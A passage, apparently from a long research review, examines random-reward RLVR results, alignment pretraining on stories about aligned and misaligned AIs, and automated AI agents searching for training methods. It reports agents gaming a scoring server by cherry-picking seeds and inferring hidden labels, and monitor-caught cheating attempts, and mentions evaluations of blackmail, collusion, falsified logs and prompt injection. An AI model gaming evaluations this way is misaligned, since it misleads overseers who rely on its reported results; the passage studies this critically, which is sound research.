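|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5 | +0.6 | 9.5 |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5 | +4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5 | +2.9 | 14.0 |
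| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5 | +13.7 | 57.0 |

The later checkpoint gained more from either set of answers. Better answers also helped, and they helped the later checkpoint most, so checkpoint and answer quality interact.

The first pair of rows is weaker evidence than it looks. The 16 runs gained an average of 4.5 points, or 72 in total, and the run that finished at 80.0% supplied 66.5 of those. The other 15 gained only about 0.4 points on average, against about 0.2 for the earlier checkpoint without its own best run. The second pair is stronger evidence, because the later checkpoint still gained about 11.7 points on average without its best run, against 2.3 for the earlier one. The starting scores also favour a positive average, because a model that starts at 13.5% can gain up to 86.5 points but lose at most 13.5. The experiment may therefore show that random training changes the later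 checkpoint more, without showing that the training pushes it towards correct answers.

The design rules out answer quality as the explanation for the whole difference. Within each pair, training rewarded exactly the same wrong answers and withheld reward from the same correct answers for both checkpoints, so the shortfall that Chen and colleagues calculate was identical. Size and architecture cannot explain the difference either, because they did not change. Stronger models may still gain more, since the later checkpoint was the stronger one. Mao and colleagues say their result does not contradict the analysis by Chen and colleagues, which concerns models that learn from their own fresh answers. Clipping also remains a possible explanation, because ρ depends on how far each model's own probabilities have moved, which can differ even when the answers are the same.

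A program had just generated the problems, so the model could not have memorised their solutions. This is evidence against contamination as the full explanation. The model could still have seen many problems of the same type during midtraining, which uses more task-focused text than pretraining does.

In a second experiment, the same team took a checkpoint from later in midtraining and replaced the training questions with random tokens, so there was no correct answer to reward by luck. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When they removed the instruction as well, no run ever scored above 23%. The instruction evidently led the model to practise something useful, perhaps laying out its steps and stating an answer. The team found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

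Shao and colleagues had found that OLMo 2 barely responded to random rewards on MATH-500, yet some OLMo 2 checkpoints responded strongly on simpler arithmetic. The extra midtraining that separates the two checkpoints amounts to about 0.13% of the text the model had already been trained on. Across twelve midtraining checkpoints, the average change from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 at only three. The checkpoint in the stored-answers experiment was the most responsive of the twelve. The effect of random rewards therefore seems to depend on which text a model was trained on and when, and model family is only a rough proxy for that.

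### What a gain over the untrained model shows

Nobody has settled why random rewards work, but the consequence for other research does not depend on the answer. Many papers on RLVR proposed a new reward, trained a Qwen model with it, and compared the result with the same model before training. That comparison measures the effect of the whole procedure, including the prompts, the updates and whatever random rewards would have done. The results of Shao and colleagues for Qwen2.5-Math-7B show how much the choice of comparison matters:

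| Reward | Gain over the untrained model (points) | Gain over random rewards (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 | 7.7 |
| Model's own majority answer | 27.1 | 5.7 |
| Correct answers, one training problem | 26.0 | 4.6 |
| Plausible wrong answers | 24.1 | 2.7 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 | −7.6 |

Every reward appears to work in the first column. In the second, rewarding boxed answers does worse than random rewards, and the lead from rewarding wrong answers is within the error of a 500-problem test, where each score has a standard error of about 2 points. The second column is an imperfect measure of what the model learned from the reward, because the effects of random and informative rewards may overlap. Training on a single problem also needs its own control, with random rewards on that same problem. Even so, a team that reported only the first column could not attribute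 the gain to its reward.

The first column also depends on how accurately the team measured the model's starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticise several papers in this field, including that of Shao and colleagues, for understating it. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a short summary of the study, gives the starting score as 64.3% instead of the reported 49.4%. From 64.3%, correct rewards would add 14.2 points and random rewards only 6.5. Shao and colleagues also found that the untrained model's score ranged from 49.4% to 68.8% depending on the prompt, and that the best prompt was Latin filler text. Much of the apparent learning may be recovery from a poorly suited prompt. The difference between correct and random rewards is 7.7 points whatever the starting score, which is a good reason to compare two trained models.

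A control with random rewards would not show whether a result holds beyond Qwen. Shao and colleagues retested two published methods, one that rewards agreement with the model's own majority answer on the test questions and one that trains on a single problem. Both worked about as well as correct rewards on Qwen models, but with few exceptions neither helped the other families. The retest largely kept the original settings, so it may understate how well the methods could work on other families. Testing on a newer Qwen model would not replace testing on another family, since Yan and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B also completes truncated test problems from memory.

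## Training on stories about well-behaved AI, retested in a production-style pipeline

In the experiments with random rewards, the results seemed to depend heavily on the text a model had already been trained on. Some alignment researchers want to use this influence deliberately. Language models are trained on a lot of writing about AI, including science fiction in which machines turn on people and technical papers about how they might. When a developer then tells a model that it is an AI assistant, the model may behave like the AIs in that writing. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. If it happens, training on text about well-behaved AIs should make a model behave better.

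*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested both predictions on 6.9B-parameter models trained from scratch. A team at OpenAI then trained a larger model on some of the same documents, with a different kind of post-training, and found little of the effect on questions that didn't resemble the documents.

### Documents about good and bad AIs

Tice and colleagues measured misalignment with 4,174 short scenarios, each offering one aligned and one misaligned action. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the model's own values. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the scenarios from texts on AI safety.

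For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, the team had other language models write thousands of documents in which an AI faced a similar choice. The documents included news stories, research papers, lecture transcripts and film plots. The AI took the aligned action in half of them and the misaligned action in the other half. The full set totalled 14.9 million documents, or about 11 billion tokens. The team wrote no documents for the other 1,503 questions, which came from a textbook, so those questions test whether an effect extends to new scenarios.

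Every model trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text and then on a midtraining mix of 50 billion tokens. The baseline trained only on ordinary text. For a filtered version, the team replaced the 8–9% of documents that a keyword list flagged as being about AI. Other versions included documents about aligned or misaligned AI. In some, these documents made up about 1% of the text, either in both stages (5 billion tokens, then 500 million) or in midtraining only (500 million). In others, 500 million tokens of them were mixed equally with ordinary text in a short extra stage after midtraining. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action on the article questions.

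| Documents added | When | Before post-training (%) | After post-training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.7 | 34.9 |
| None, AI text filtered out | – | 30.9 | 30.8 |
| Aligned | both stages | 9.2 | 13.2 |
| Aligned | midtraining only | 6.0 | 24.2 |
| Aligned | after midtraining | 0.9 | 15.2 |
| Misaligned | both stages | 50.8 | 26.9 |
| Misaligned | midtraining only | 67.2 | 44.6 |
| Misaligned | after midtraining | 73.5 | 45.7 |

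Before post-training, the aligned documents had a very large effect. This extended to the textbook questions, where the rate fell from 39.6% to 5.9% when the documents were in both stages. The paper's headline evidence for the harmful direction, a rise from 45% to 51%, is much weaker. The team asked every question with the options in both orders, so a model that ignored their content would score 50%. The rates of 67% and 74% from later insertion are better evidence because guessing could not produce them.

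Training one model from start to finish took about 20,000 GPU-hours, or $35,000, so the team trained only one per condition. The error bars, mostly one or two points, come from asking the questions in eight different formats. They don't show how much the results would vary with a new seed.

The textbook questions are also less independent than they sound, since the same model wrote them in the same two-option format about many of the same dangers. A commenter on *Alignment Pretraining*, an earlier version of the study that the team posted on LessWrong in December 2025, guessed that much of the effect came from how closely the documents resembled the questions. Tice and colleagues accept that this may be the main reason their documents did so much better than two collections of fiction about admirable characters, one of which consisted of classic novels rewritten to include a kind AI companion.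 They also suggest that the fiction did worse because novels spend most of their words on plot and scenery, or because a 6.9B model can't apply a lesson from a gentle story to a high-stakes decision.

### What ordinary post-training did

All the models then went through the same SFT and DPO, which included safety examples. This reduced the differences between the models but did not eliminate them. With aligned documents in midtraining only, the advantage over the baseline fell from 39 points to 11, partly because post-training made the aligned model worse. Tice and colleagues attribute this decline to a mismatch between the safety examples, which dealt mainly with toxic or dangerous requests from users, and the documents, which dealt with deception and power-seeking by the AI itself. Aligned documents also gave no protection against later fine-tuning on harmful medical, financial or sporting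 advice, which made all the models broadly misaligned.

Surprisingly, the model trained on misaligned documents in both pretraining and midtraining finished 8 points better than the baseline, while the one trained on them only in midtraining finished about 10 points worse. Both had the same midtraining documents, so the difference comes either from the first model's extra 5 billion pretraining tokens about badly behaved AIs or from chance. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

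The December version added misaligned documents only in midtraining and found that the post-trained model was worse than the baseline (60% against 46%), which agrees with the midtraining row of the later table. It also reported that harmless fine-tuning on code and multiple-choice questions mostly undid the benefits of post-training, returning the baseline and the misaligned model to their earlier rates. But the revised paper repeated this test with about six times as much fine-tuning, and the models did not revert.

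### The retest at OpenAI

Tomek Korbak and colleagues described the retest in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026). They made three versions of a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025. They trained one on 230,000 of the aligned documents (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number of misaligned documents, and the third on neither. All three then went through SFT and RLVR on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks.

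The team left out safety training because it might have strengthened or interfered with the effect of the documents. The finished models did about equally well on tests of science and programming, so differences in general ability are unlikely to explain the alignment results.

On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the model trained on aligned documents did best and the one trained on misaligned documents did worst, as expected, with the baseline in between. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and even smaller on the textbook questions. But all three models chose the aligned action much more often than the 6.9B models had, which left less room for improvement and may partly explain the smaller gaps.

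Seven chat evaluations followed, including tests of compliance with OpenAI's written rules for its models, tests of deception in conversations drawn from ChatGPT traffic, and a scenario in which the model could blackmail a person to avoid being replaced. The model trained on aligned documents and the one trained on misaligned documents scored similarly on five of the seven. The first did better in the blackmail scenario, and the second did better on a benchmark of difficult trade-offs involving human well-being. Both models matched or beat the baseline on every chat evaluation.

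The last group of evaluations was agentic, so the model had to carry out a task through a series of actions. Some of these evaluations gave it chances to break rules secretly. Others set coding problems that it could pass only by cheating. The aligned-document model did best on two of the tests for secret rule-breaking, which involved collusion and falsified logs, and worst on another, which involved checking long documents. The three models' average scores across all the agentic evaluations did not differ significantly.

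The OpenAI team writes in its summary that the effects of misaligned documents tend to disappear with reasoning training. This fits the chat and agentic results better than the multiple-choice results, where the team reports a clear difference.

### What the misaligned documents add

The aligned-document model did as well as or better than the baseline on every chat evaluation, but a third model, trained on stories about badly behaved AIs, improved about as much. This makes it hard to attribute the aligned-document model's gains to imitation of well-behaved AIs. Without the third model, readers would naturally have drawn that conclusion.

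An arm with the opposite content divides the benefit into two parts. Let *n* be the misalignment rate without documents, *a* the rate with aligned documents and *m* the rate with misaligned ones. The benefit of aligned documents is then

*n* − *a* = [ *n* − (*a* + *m*)/2 ] + (*m* − *a*)/2

The part in square brackets is the effect common to both kinds of document, and the rest depends on which behaviour they show. In the post-trained models of Tice and colleagues, the split between the two differs greatly with where the documents were inserted. Aligned documents lowered the misalignment rate by about 22 points when inserted in both stages, and 15 of those points were common to both kinds. When inserted only in midtraining, they lowered it by about 11 points, nearly all of which depended on the behaviour shown.

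The split assumes that good and bad examples have equal and opposite effects. If good examples have a larger effect, some of the common part is due to the behaviour shown. But that could not explain why a model trained on misaligned documents did better than one trained on neither kind in the original study and on some of OpenAI's chat evaluations.

The OpenAI team suggests that both aligned and misaligned documents make alignment more salient to the model, so it later learns good behaviour more efficiently from reinforcement learning. This is plausible because each document gives the AI's reasons for rejecting the alternative, so even a misaligned document describes the aligned option. The team calls this only a hypothesis and says it has no good explanation for why misaligned documents sometimes did better than aligned ones.

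However, each model also trained on 340 million more tokens than the baseline, all written by language models. To attribute the result to the topic, the team would have needed a fourth model trained on the same amount of synthetic text about something unrelated.

### Too many differences to isolate one

The two studies used documents from the same project, but little else was the same:

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
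|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9B, trained from scratch | o4-mini size, already pretrained |
| Documents | 500 million to 5.5 billion tokens | about 340 million tokens |
| Insertion | in both stages, in midtraining, or just after it | between pretraining and post-training |
| Other text mixed in | yes | none |
| Later training | SFT and DPO, with safety examples | SFT and RLVR, without safety examples |
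| Answers | no reasoning first | reasoning first |
| Evaluations | two-option questions and personality tests | two-option questions, chat and agentic tasks |

The two-option questions are the only evaluation both teams ran, so only those results can be compared directly. The smaller gap could come from the larger model, the smaller number of documents, the reinforcement learning, the reasoning before answering, or some combination. The three runs changed all of these factors together, so nobody can tell which of them matter.

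Tice and colleagues did not run chat or agentic evaluations, so the OpenAI results on those evaluations are not a failed replication. The models Tice and colleagues trained lacked the skills for agentic tasks, and their paper had warned that it was unknown whether the effect would survive more extensive post-training. The OpenAI results also show, as the original study could not, that the effect fades from multiple-choice questions to agentic tasks. Each OpenAI model had the same training for every evaluation, so the fading must come from differences between the evaluations. The OpenAI team attributes it to the evaluations resembling the documents less and less, but the evaluations also differ in difficulty and format.

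The OpenAI team described its results as preliminary. It noted that it had tried only one kind of document, that it may have used too few, and that inserting them earlier might work better. It also warned that the documents might have made the models better at recognising tests, in which case a higher score would not mean better behaviour in use. The team remained enthusiastic about other versions of the method.

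### Changing only the later training

Testing whether later training matters requires varying it while keeping the documents and the model the same. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) did this in an invented world where an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. Some midtraining documents described AIs that followed a charter of fairness rules, and others described AIs that always chose the cheapest crew. The team trained versions of GLM-4.5-Air, a 110B model, on 190 million tokens of one kind or the other, then fine-tuned both on 8,192 examples in which the crew chosen under the charter was also the cheapest.

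When following the charter meant not choosing the cheapest crew, the charter model followed the charter 90% of the time, and the other model chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. Both models had the same fine-tuning, so the behaviour described in the documents clearly affected their choices here, regardless of the results of OpenAI's chat evaluations.

The effect was also easy to override. After the team replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2%) with cases in which the assistant chose the cheapest crew over the one the charter required, the charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still recited and endorsed the charter about as readily as before, so an evaluation limited to questions about its principles would have missed the change.

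Replacing SFT with reinforcement learning also weakened the effect. In a 26B Gemma model, charter documents gave a 34% uplift over the control after SFT but only 8% after GRPO without written reasoning. When the model reasoned first, the documents gave it a moderate advantage, which shrank slightly during reinforcement learning. The model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning and still chose the cheapest crew.

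Later training therefore changes the effect of midtraining documents, at least in this setting. This makes reinforcement learning a plausible explanation for OpenAI's weak results, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning was the cause. Baines and colleagues ran most conditions with a single seed, and choosing a crew is very different from deciding whether to deceive someone.

Anthropic's results with its own models were more encouraging. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes training models on documents about the constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave) and on fictional stories about admirable AIs. In one experiment, the rate of blackmail in a test scenario fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefit of constitution documents lasted through reinforcement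 learning.

This conflicts with the OpenAI results less than it first appears. Anthropic's reinforcement learning used tasks aimed at harmlessness, so it encouraged the same behaviour as the documents, whereas OpenAI's included no safety tasks. Anthropic's documents also explained principles and character at length rather than showing an AI choosing between two actions. Blackmail was also the only chat evaluation on which OpenAI's aligned documents clearly did better than the misaligned ones. However, Kutasov and colleagues compared training with their documents to training without them, so their results can't show how much of the benefit came from the good behaviour in the stories.

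### Follow-up by the original team

Tice and several co-authors work at Geodesic Research, a non-profit that has since written that alignment pretraining is "not a one-size-fits-all solution" under production post-training. Its researchers now plan to apply midtraining and SFT to large open models, then train them with the kind of agentic reinforcement learning that companies use, a step the original study left out.

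In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), again including Tice and Korbak, tested a related method. They trained models on documents saying that AIs may misbehave only in a special context, marked by a newly invented token. They then fine-tuned the models on harmful advice with that token in the prompt, hoping that the bad behaviour would appear only with the token. On tests unrelated to the advice and without the token, the method lowered a 120B model's misalignment to 17%, from 41% in a model fine-tuned with the same prompts but not trained on the special documents.

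The success with the 120B model did not carry over reliably to 30B and 550B models from the same family. A simple trend with size would not produce this pattern, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the method is sensitive to training settings. If so, a team might have abandoned the idea after testing only the 30B model, or expected it to work at 550B after testing only the 120B model.

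## Methods found by automated search on small models, then tried on larger ones

O'Brien and colleagues tried one method at three model sizes, but AI agents can now try hundreds of methods at one small size. An agent can propose a training method, run it, read the score and repeat without waiting for a person. In two studies of such searches that Anthropic published in 2026, researchers took methods that had performed best on small models and tried them on larger ones. The methods had little success in the first study and much more in the second.

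A method that wins an automated search needs this kind of retest more than an ordinary method does. The agents kept it because it scored well on particular models and tests, so some of its score may come from luck or quirks of that setup.

### Weak-to-strong supervision

The first study addressed a problem posed in OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). RLHF relies on people to tell good answers from bad ones, which they may be unable to do for a model far more capable than themselves. To study this problem before such models exist, Burns and colleagues replaced the people with a small model, the teacher. They fine-tuned the teacher on correct labels for a task, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on those labels, including the mistakes. They also fine-tuned a copy of the larger model on correct labels to measure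 the ceiling, which is how well the student could have done with perfect supervision.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance from teacher to ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Suppose the task is to pick the better of two chat answers. The teacher is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80%, and the student reaches 75%. The student has recovered 15 of the 20 points between teacher and ceiling, so the PGR is 0.75. A student no better than its teacher scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Because the PGR is divided by the gap, it is very sensitive to error when the gap is small. A one-point error in the student's accuracy changes the PGR by 0.05 if the gap is 20 points, but by 0.25 if the gap is 4.

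Plain fine-tuning on labels from a GPT-2-level teacher let GPT-4 recover about half of the gap on language tasks. Adding a loss term that strengthened GPT-4's confidence in its own predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Results were much worse on the reward-modeling task of predicting which chat answers people prefer. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against the correct labels many times during development, but they excluded GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks from those checks. Their GPT-4 results are therefore a fair test of methods developed on smaller models.

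### Nine agents and a score of 0.97

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the chat-preference version of this problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5B parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4B. The team chose these models partly because a fine-tuning run took less than two hours.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents then worked for five days, a total of 800 hours across all agents, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent had its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague starting direction, and they shared their findings on a forum. The agents could not see the correct labels. They sent predictions to a server, which returned the PGR.

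The 0.97 comes from the same test set that the agents queried throughout, with no limit on submissions. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect made it a validation set, used to choose between methods rather than to make a final measurement. Some agents deliberately exploited this access. In an extreme case, an agent trained the same method with many seeds, kept the model that happened to score best, and used it to train the next generation. This raised the score without improving the method. Agents also changed their answer to a single test question and inferred the correct label from whether the PGR rose or fell. Limiting submissions suppressed these exploits only when the limit was very tight, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours.

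*Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study for general readers, reports that the team detected and disqualified entries that gamed the set-up. But its examples are shortcuts on mathematics and coding tasks, not hand-picked seeds.

New data gives a better test of the methods. The researchers tried two of them on mathematics and coding tasks, in which the student judges whether a solution is correct. They let themselves retune the settings but not change the methods. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, still about twice the best result from human tuning. The second method scored 0.75 on mathematics and made the student worse on code. Wen and colleagues explain that it relies heavily on the student's judgements before training, which are much less accurate for code than for mathematics.

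With the same models, a new dataset was enough to halve one method's score and make the other method harmful. The accuracy of the student's judgements before training plausibly affects how well the methods work, and it could easily differ in another model too.

### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

The team next tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using chat comparisons and Anthropic's production training system. The best configuration improved the score on data kept out of training by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

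Anthropic's two accounts differ on which method was tested on Sonnet 4. In the technical post, Wen and colleagues identify it as "EM posterior", which had a PGR of 0.78 on the small models. In the summary, Anthropic calls it the agents' "most effective method", but the technical post lists another method at 0.93 and an overall best of 0.97. The technical post is probably right, because its explanation of the failure involves a quantity that EM posterior depends on. If so, the method that scored 0.97 was never tested on Sonnet 4, since the team tried only one method there.

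EM posterior is meant to correct the teacher's mistakes before the student learns from them. The untrained student is first prompted to choose the better of two answers, using several prompts and both answer orders, and the method records how strongly the student favours one. It also estimates how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of example, then combines these error rates with the student's preferences using Bayes' rule.

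Suppose the teacher prefers answer A and is right 70% of the time, whichever answer is better. Its label multiplies the odds in favour of A by 7/3. If the student leans towards B by 4 to 1, the odds for A become

1/4 × 7/3 = 7/12

or a probability of 37%. The method has overruled the teacher. But if the student has no leaning, the odds start at 1 to 1 and the probability of A is 70%, exactly what the teacher's label implied. The student trains on these probabilities, and the method then uses its improved predictions to estimate the teacher's errors again. It does this twice.

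According to Wen and colleagues, the base model's leanings on the production data were too weak to correct many labels, as in the second case in the example. They suspect they failed to elicit the model's knowledge because they asked only for a one-letter choice, without any reasoning first. This diagnosis is sensible and resembles their explanation for the method that failed on code, but they reached it after the fact, and the trial changed the model, the data and the training system together. Running the method on the same production data with the small Qwen models would help to show whether the data or the model was responsible.

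The size of the failure is also hard to judge, because the team reported the result in points rather than as a PGR. A gain of 0.5 points is 5% of the possible improvement if perfect labels would have added ten points, but half of it if they would have added only one.

### Ten alignment failures

The second study gave the agents more targets and a broader score. Chen Yueh-Han (not the Chen of the study on random rewards), Wen and Kirchner first described it in August 2026 in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They later changed the title to *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which drops "reliably" and limits the claim to failures that researchers already know how to measure.

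The ten failures included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours on an open model of 2B to 7B parameters. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one processor. On each of three to five benchmarks, the team measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closed. They combined these shares using a geometric mean, which multiplies them and then takes a root, so a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve the result on just one benchmark. According to Anthropic, the searches closed between 26% and 96% of the gap.

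The team rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities, but each test had only 200 or 300 questions, so this check could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points. The winning methods lowered the instruction-following score in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

Each failure also had a benchmark that the agents never saw, and the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on it in all ten cases. The team then used this benchmark to choose among the leading methods. Since that choice favours methods that got lucky on the benchmark, the team tested the chosen methods with Petri, which had played no part in any selection. Petri is a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and converses with the model under test. The chosen methods improved behaviour for almost every failure and conversation length.

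Scoring on several benchmarks at once mattered because methods found using only one did not carry over to others. When a team of agents worked on prompt injection with a single benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but −11.9% and 2.0% on the other two benchmarks in the full search. The researchers repeated the experiment on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), with three teams of eight agents, each scored on a different benchmark. All three teams improved on their own benchmark, but on the benchmarks they had not seen, the average change from the untrained model was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1. Anyone who looked only at the benchmark used for scoring would have mistaken these methods for fixes.

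### The best of 150 noisy scores

A search typically scored about 150 methods, and Chen and colleagues note that the winner's score is biased upwards for that reason. Suppose all 150 methods are equally good and lead the model to behave well in half of all possible scenarios. On a benchmark of 200 scenarios, about the average size in the study, each score has a standard error of 3.5 points. The highest of 150 independent scores will on average be about 2.65 standard errors above the true value:

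50 + 2.65 × 3.5 ≈ 59

Suppose an automated search compares methods that are all equally good, with true scores of about 50, and the winner appears nine points better than the others by chance. Repeating the whole search would produce another winner with a similar lead. The winning method's score would fall back to about 50 only if that method were tested afresh.

The inflation shrinks when the methods really do differ, because the winner is then more likely to have won on merit. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for this. If *s* is the standard deviation of the methods' true quality and *e* is the standard error of each score, the best of 150 overstates its own quality by an average of

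2.65 × *e*² / √(*s*² + *e*²)

With *e* at 3.5 points and *s* at zero, this gives the nine points of the example. If *s* is 10 points instead, it gives about 3 points, and the winner's true advantage over the average method is about 25 points. Combining several benchmarks reduces the noise further. Therefore, when the winner of a search closed 80% or 90% of the gap, luck in the selection cannot explain most of that result, but it can easily decide which of several good methods comes first.

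The measured inflation varies as widely as the formula suggests. Hu and Tang had Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep any version that scored higher on a fixed set of questions. The final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on fresh questions when the set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) examined automated searches for ordinary classification models on 58 datasets. The candidate with the best test score beat the one a separate validation set would have picked by only 0.11 points when the search had tried 2 candidates, and by 0.27 points after 80.

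Hand-picking seeds is the extreme case, in which *s* is zero because every candidate is the same method. In the August study, a monitor caught 39 cheating attempts among 1,601 methods, and 26 of them were reruns of the same method in the hope of a better score. One agent described this in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One lucky rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none became a reported result.

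Agents that search honestly can also get a high score by luck if they try many small variations on one technique, even when each variation has a good reason behind it. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods used the same basic technique, which was training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

Petri scores from further down the leaderboard are consistent with this. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5 for deception, a method near the middle of the leaderboard 5.4, and the winner 5.7. For prompt injection the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The mid-ranked method had already achieved nearly all of the improvement. Chen and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks or the small models may have reached their limits, or that returns are diminishing but have not stopped. Selection by luck would also narrow the gap between the middle and the top,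 because a lead that comes from noise on one test disappears on the next.

### Write-ups frozen before the results

The August study guarded against a related problem, explanations invented to fit a result. Before training, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method and data and explaining why it expected the method to work. The system froze this text before anyone saw a score and later posted it beside the result. A monitor compared the text with the code and rejected the method if they differed in any way that mattered. If the agent edited the code, it had to seek approval again.

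Freezing a paper resembles preregistration, but it covers one method at a time and does not limit how many methods an agent may try. The best score among 150 frozen papers is therefore as inflated as it would be if the papers had not been frozen. Freezing does preserve the failures, so a reader can count the attempts.

A good score also does not confirm the paper's explanation of why a method works. The winning method for deception trained Gemma 2B on pairs of examples that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. According to the write-up, this would teach the model to respond to the truth of a statement rather than contradict everything. But the recipe mixed six kinds of example, and the 82% score is for the whole mixture. A search compares complete recipes, so it can find a method that works without showing which part is responsible.

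The team ran some ablations of the search itself, on sycophancy. When the agents could use only SFT but could build any training data, their best method closed 4.5% of the gap. Allowing one extra loss term, which trains the model to stay close to the answers of a frozen copy of itself, raised this to 18.7%. With no restrictions, the best method closed 26.4%. Chen and colleagues conclude that, for this failure and this model, the training objective mattered more than the data.

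Each condition was run as a single search, and another set of ablations shows how much results vary between searches. Agents with full internet access reached 23.3% after 150 methods, while agents with only a stored literature review reached 29.4%. Removing internet access is unlikely to have helped, and the researchers say that repeated searches differed by more than the gaps between these conditions. The increase from 4.5% to 18.7% is more than twice as large as this 6.1-point gap, so it is better evidence, but still not firm.

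### Larger open models, and searches on large models

To test transfer, Chen and colleagues ran the method they had selected for each failure on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The improvement on the unseen benchmark persisted in all ten cases. The method for deception, for example, came from a search on the 2B Gemma model and also worked on the 9B one. In four cases the larger model belonged to a different family. One of these was the method for power seeking, which came from a search on a 3B Llama model and also worked on a 14B Phi model.

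These runs support inference from small models to somewhat larger ones, because the agents had searched only on the small models. However, none of the larger models had more than 14B parameters. Each was compared with itself before training, so the results show that the methods still helped, but not whether the method that did best on the small model would also have done best on the larger one.

The same paper contains a more striking result, which readers could easily mistake for a stronger version of this one. Claude Sonnet 5 acted as the researcher and tried to improve an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. The checkpoint had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 training sets in about 60 hours. The best one, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

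That experiment scored every candidate by using it to train the Opus checkpoint, so no finding had to transfer from a small model to a large one. The researcher was weaker than the model it was improving, but the experiments ran at full scale. The 65% is the best of more than 50 scores on the audit that guided the search, so it may be somewhat inflated.

Searches on GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B also tested methods directly on the larger models, which avoids inferring from small-model results but takes far more compute. Each search used twelve agents with eight GPUs apiece for seven days, or about 16,000 GPU-hours. Training 150 methods for half an hour each, as in the small searches, takes about 75 GPU-hours.

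### Why the two studies came out differently

The trials on larger models differed in almost every respect:

| | Weak-to-strong study | Ten alignment failures |
|---|---|---|
| Models used in the search | 0.5B teacher, 4B student | 2B to 7B |
| Tests that guided the search | one chat-preference task | three to five benchmarks per failure |
| Larger model | Claude Sonnet 4 | open models of 4B to 14B |
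| Methods tried on it | one | ten |
| Evaluation on the larger model | production chat comparisons | same unseen benchmark as before, and Petri |
| Outcome | +0.5 points, within noise | improvement in all ten cases |

A broad score like the one in the August study probably helps a method work on new tests, but neither study shows how much it helps with new models. In the August study's own experiments, agents given a single benchmark found methods that did not generalise, but those experiments changed only the test and kept the same model. The trial on Sonnet 4 stayed with chat preferences and changed the model, the data and the training system, so the August experiments do not establish that the broader score explains the difference in results. A broad score is also not always needed for a method to work on new tests, since the April study's best method came from a search on one task and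 still carried over to mathematics.

The kind of method may matter more. EM posterior needs a base model that already clearly tends towards the better answer, and Sonnet 4 apparently did not when prompted that way. The August agents, by contrast, mostly refined established techniques. On power seeking, for instance, 95% of their methods used preference optimisation, chiefly DPO. A technique becomes established partly because it has worked for other people on other models, so there is already some evidence that it transfers before the search begins.

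The August methods also had an easier task. Chen and colleagues picked small models with plenty of room to improve, and a method passed the larger-model test if it beat no training at all. The move from the 4B student to Sonnet 4 was a much bigger step, and the data was unfamiliar too. We can infer little about how often such methods fail from one disappointing trial, or about production models from ten successes at up to 14B. Trying the ten August methods on Sonnet 4, or EM posterior on a 14B open model with the original chat data, would make the two studies much easier to compare.

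Small searches can also miss methods that would work at a larger scale. Wen and colleagues report that ideas based on reinforcement learning mostly failed on their small models, which lacked the necessary abilities, but might succeed on more capable ones. Retesting only the winners cannot reveal this error, because it leaves out the methods the agents discarded. The August searches could also have missed such methods, since half an hour on one processor left little room for reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and OpenAI's retest of alignment midtraining gives some reason to doubt that they would.

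## What the cases share, and how often findings survive

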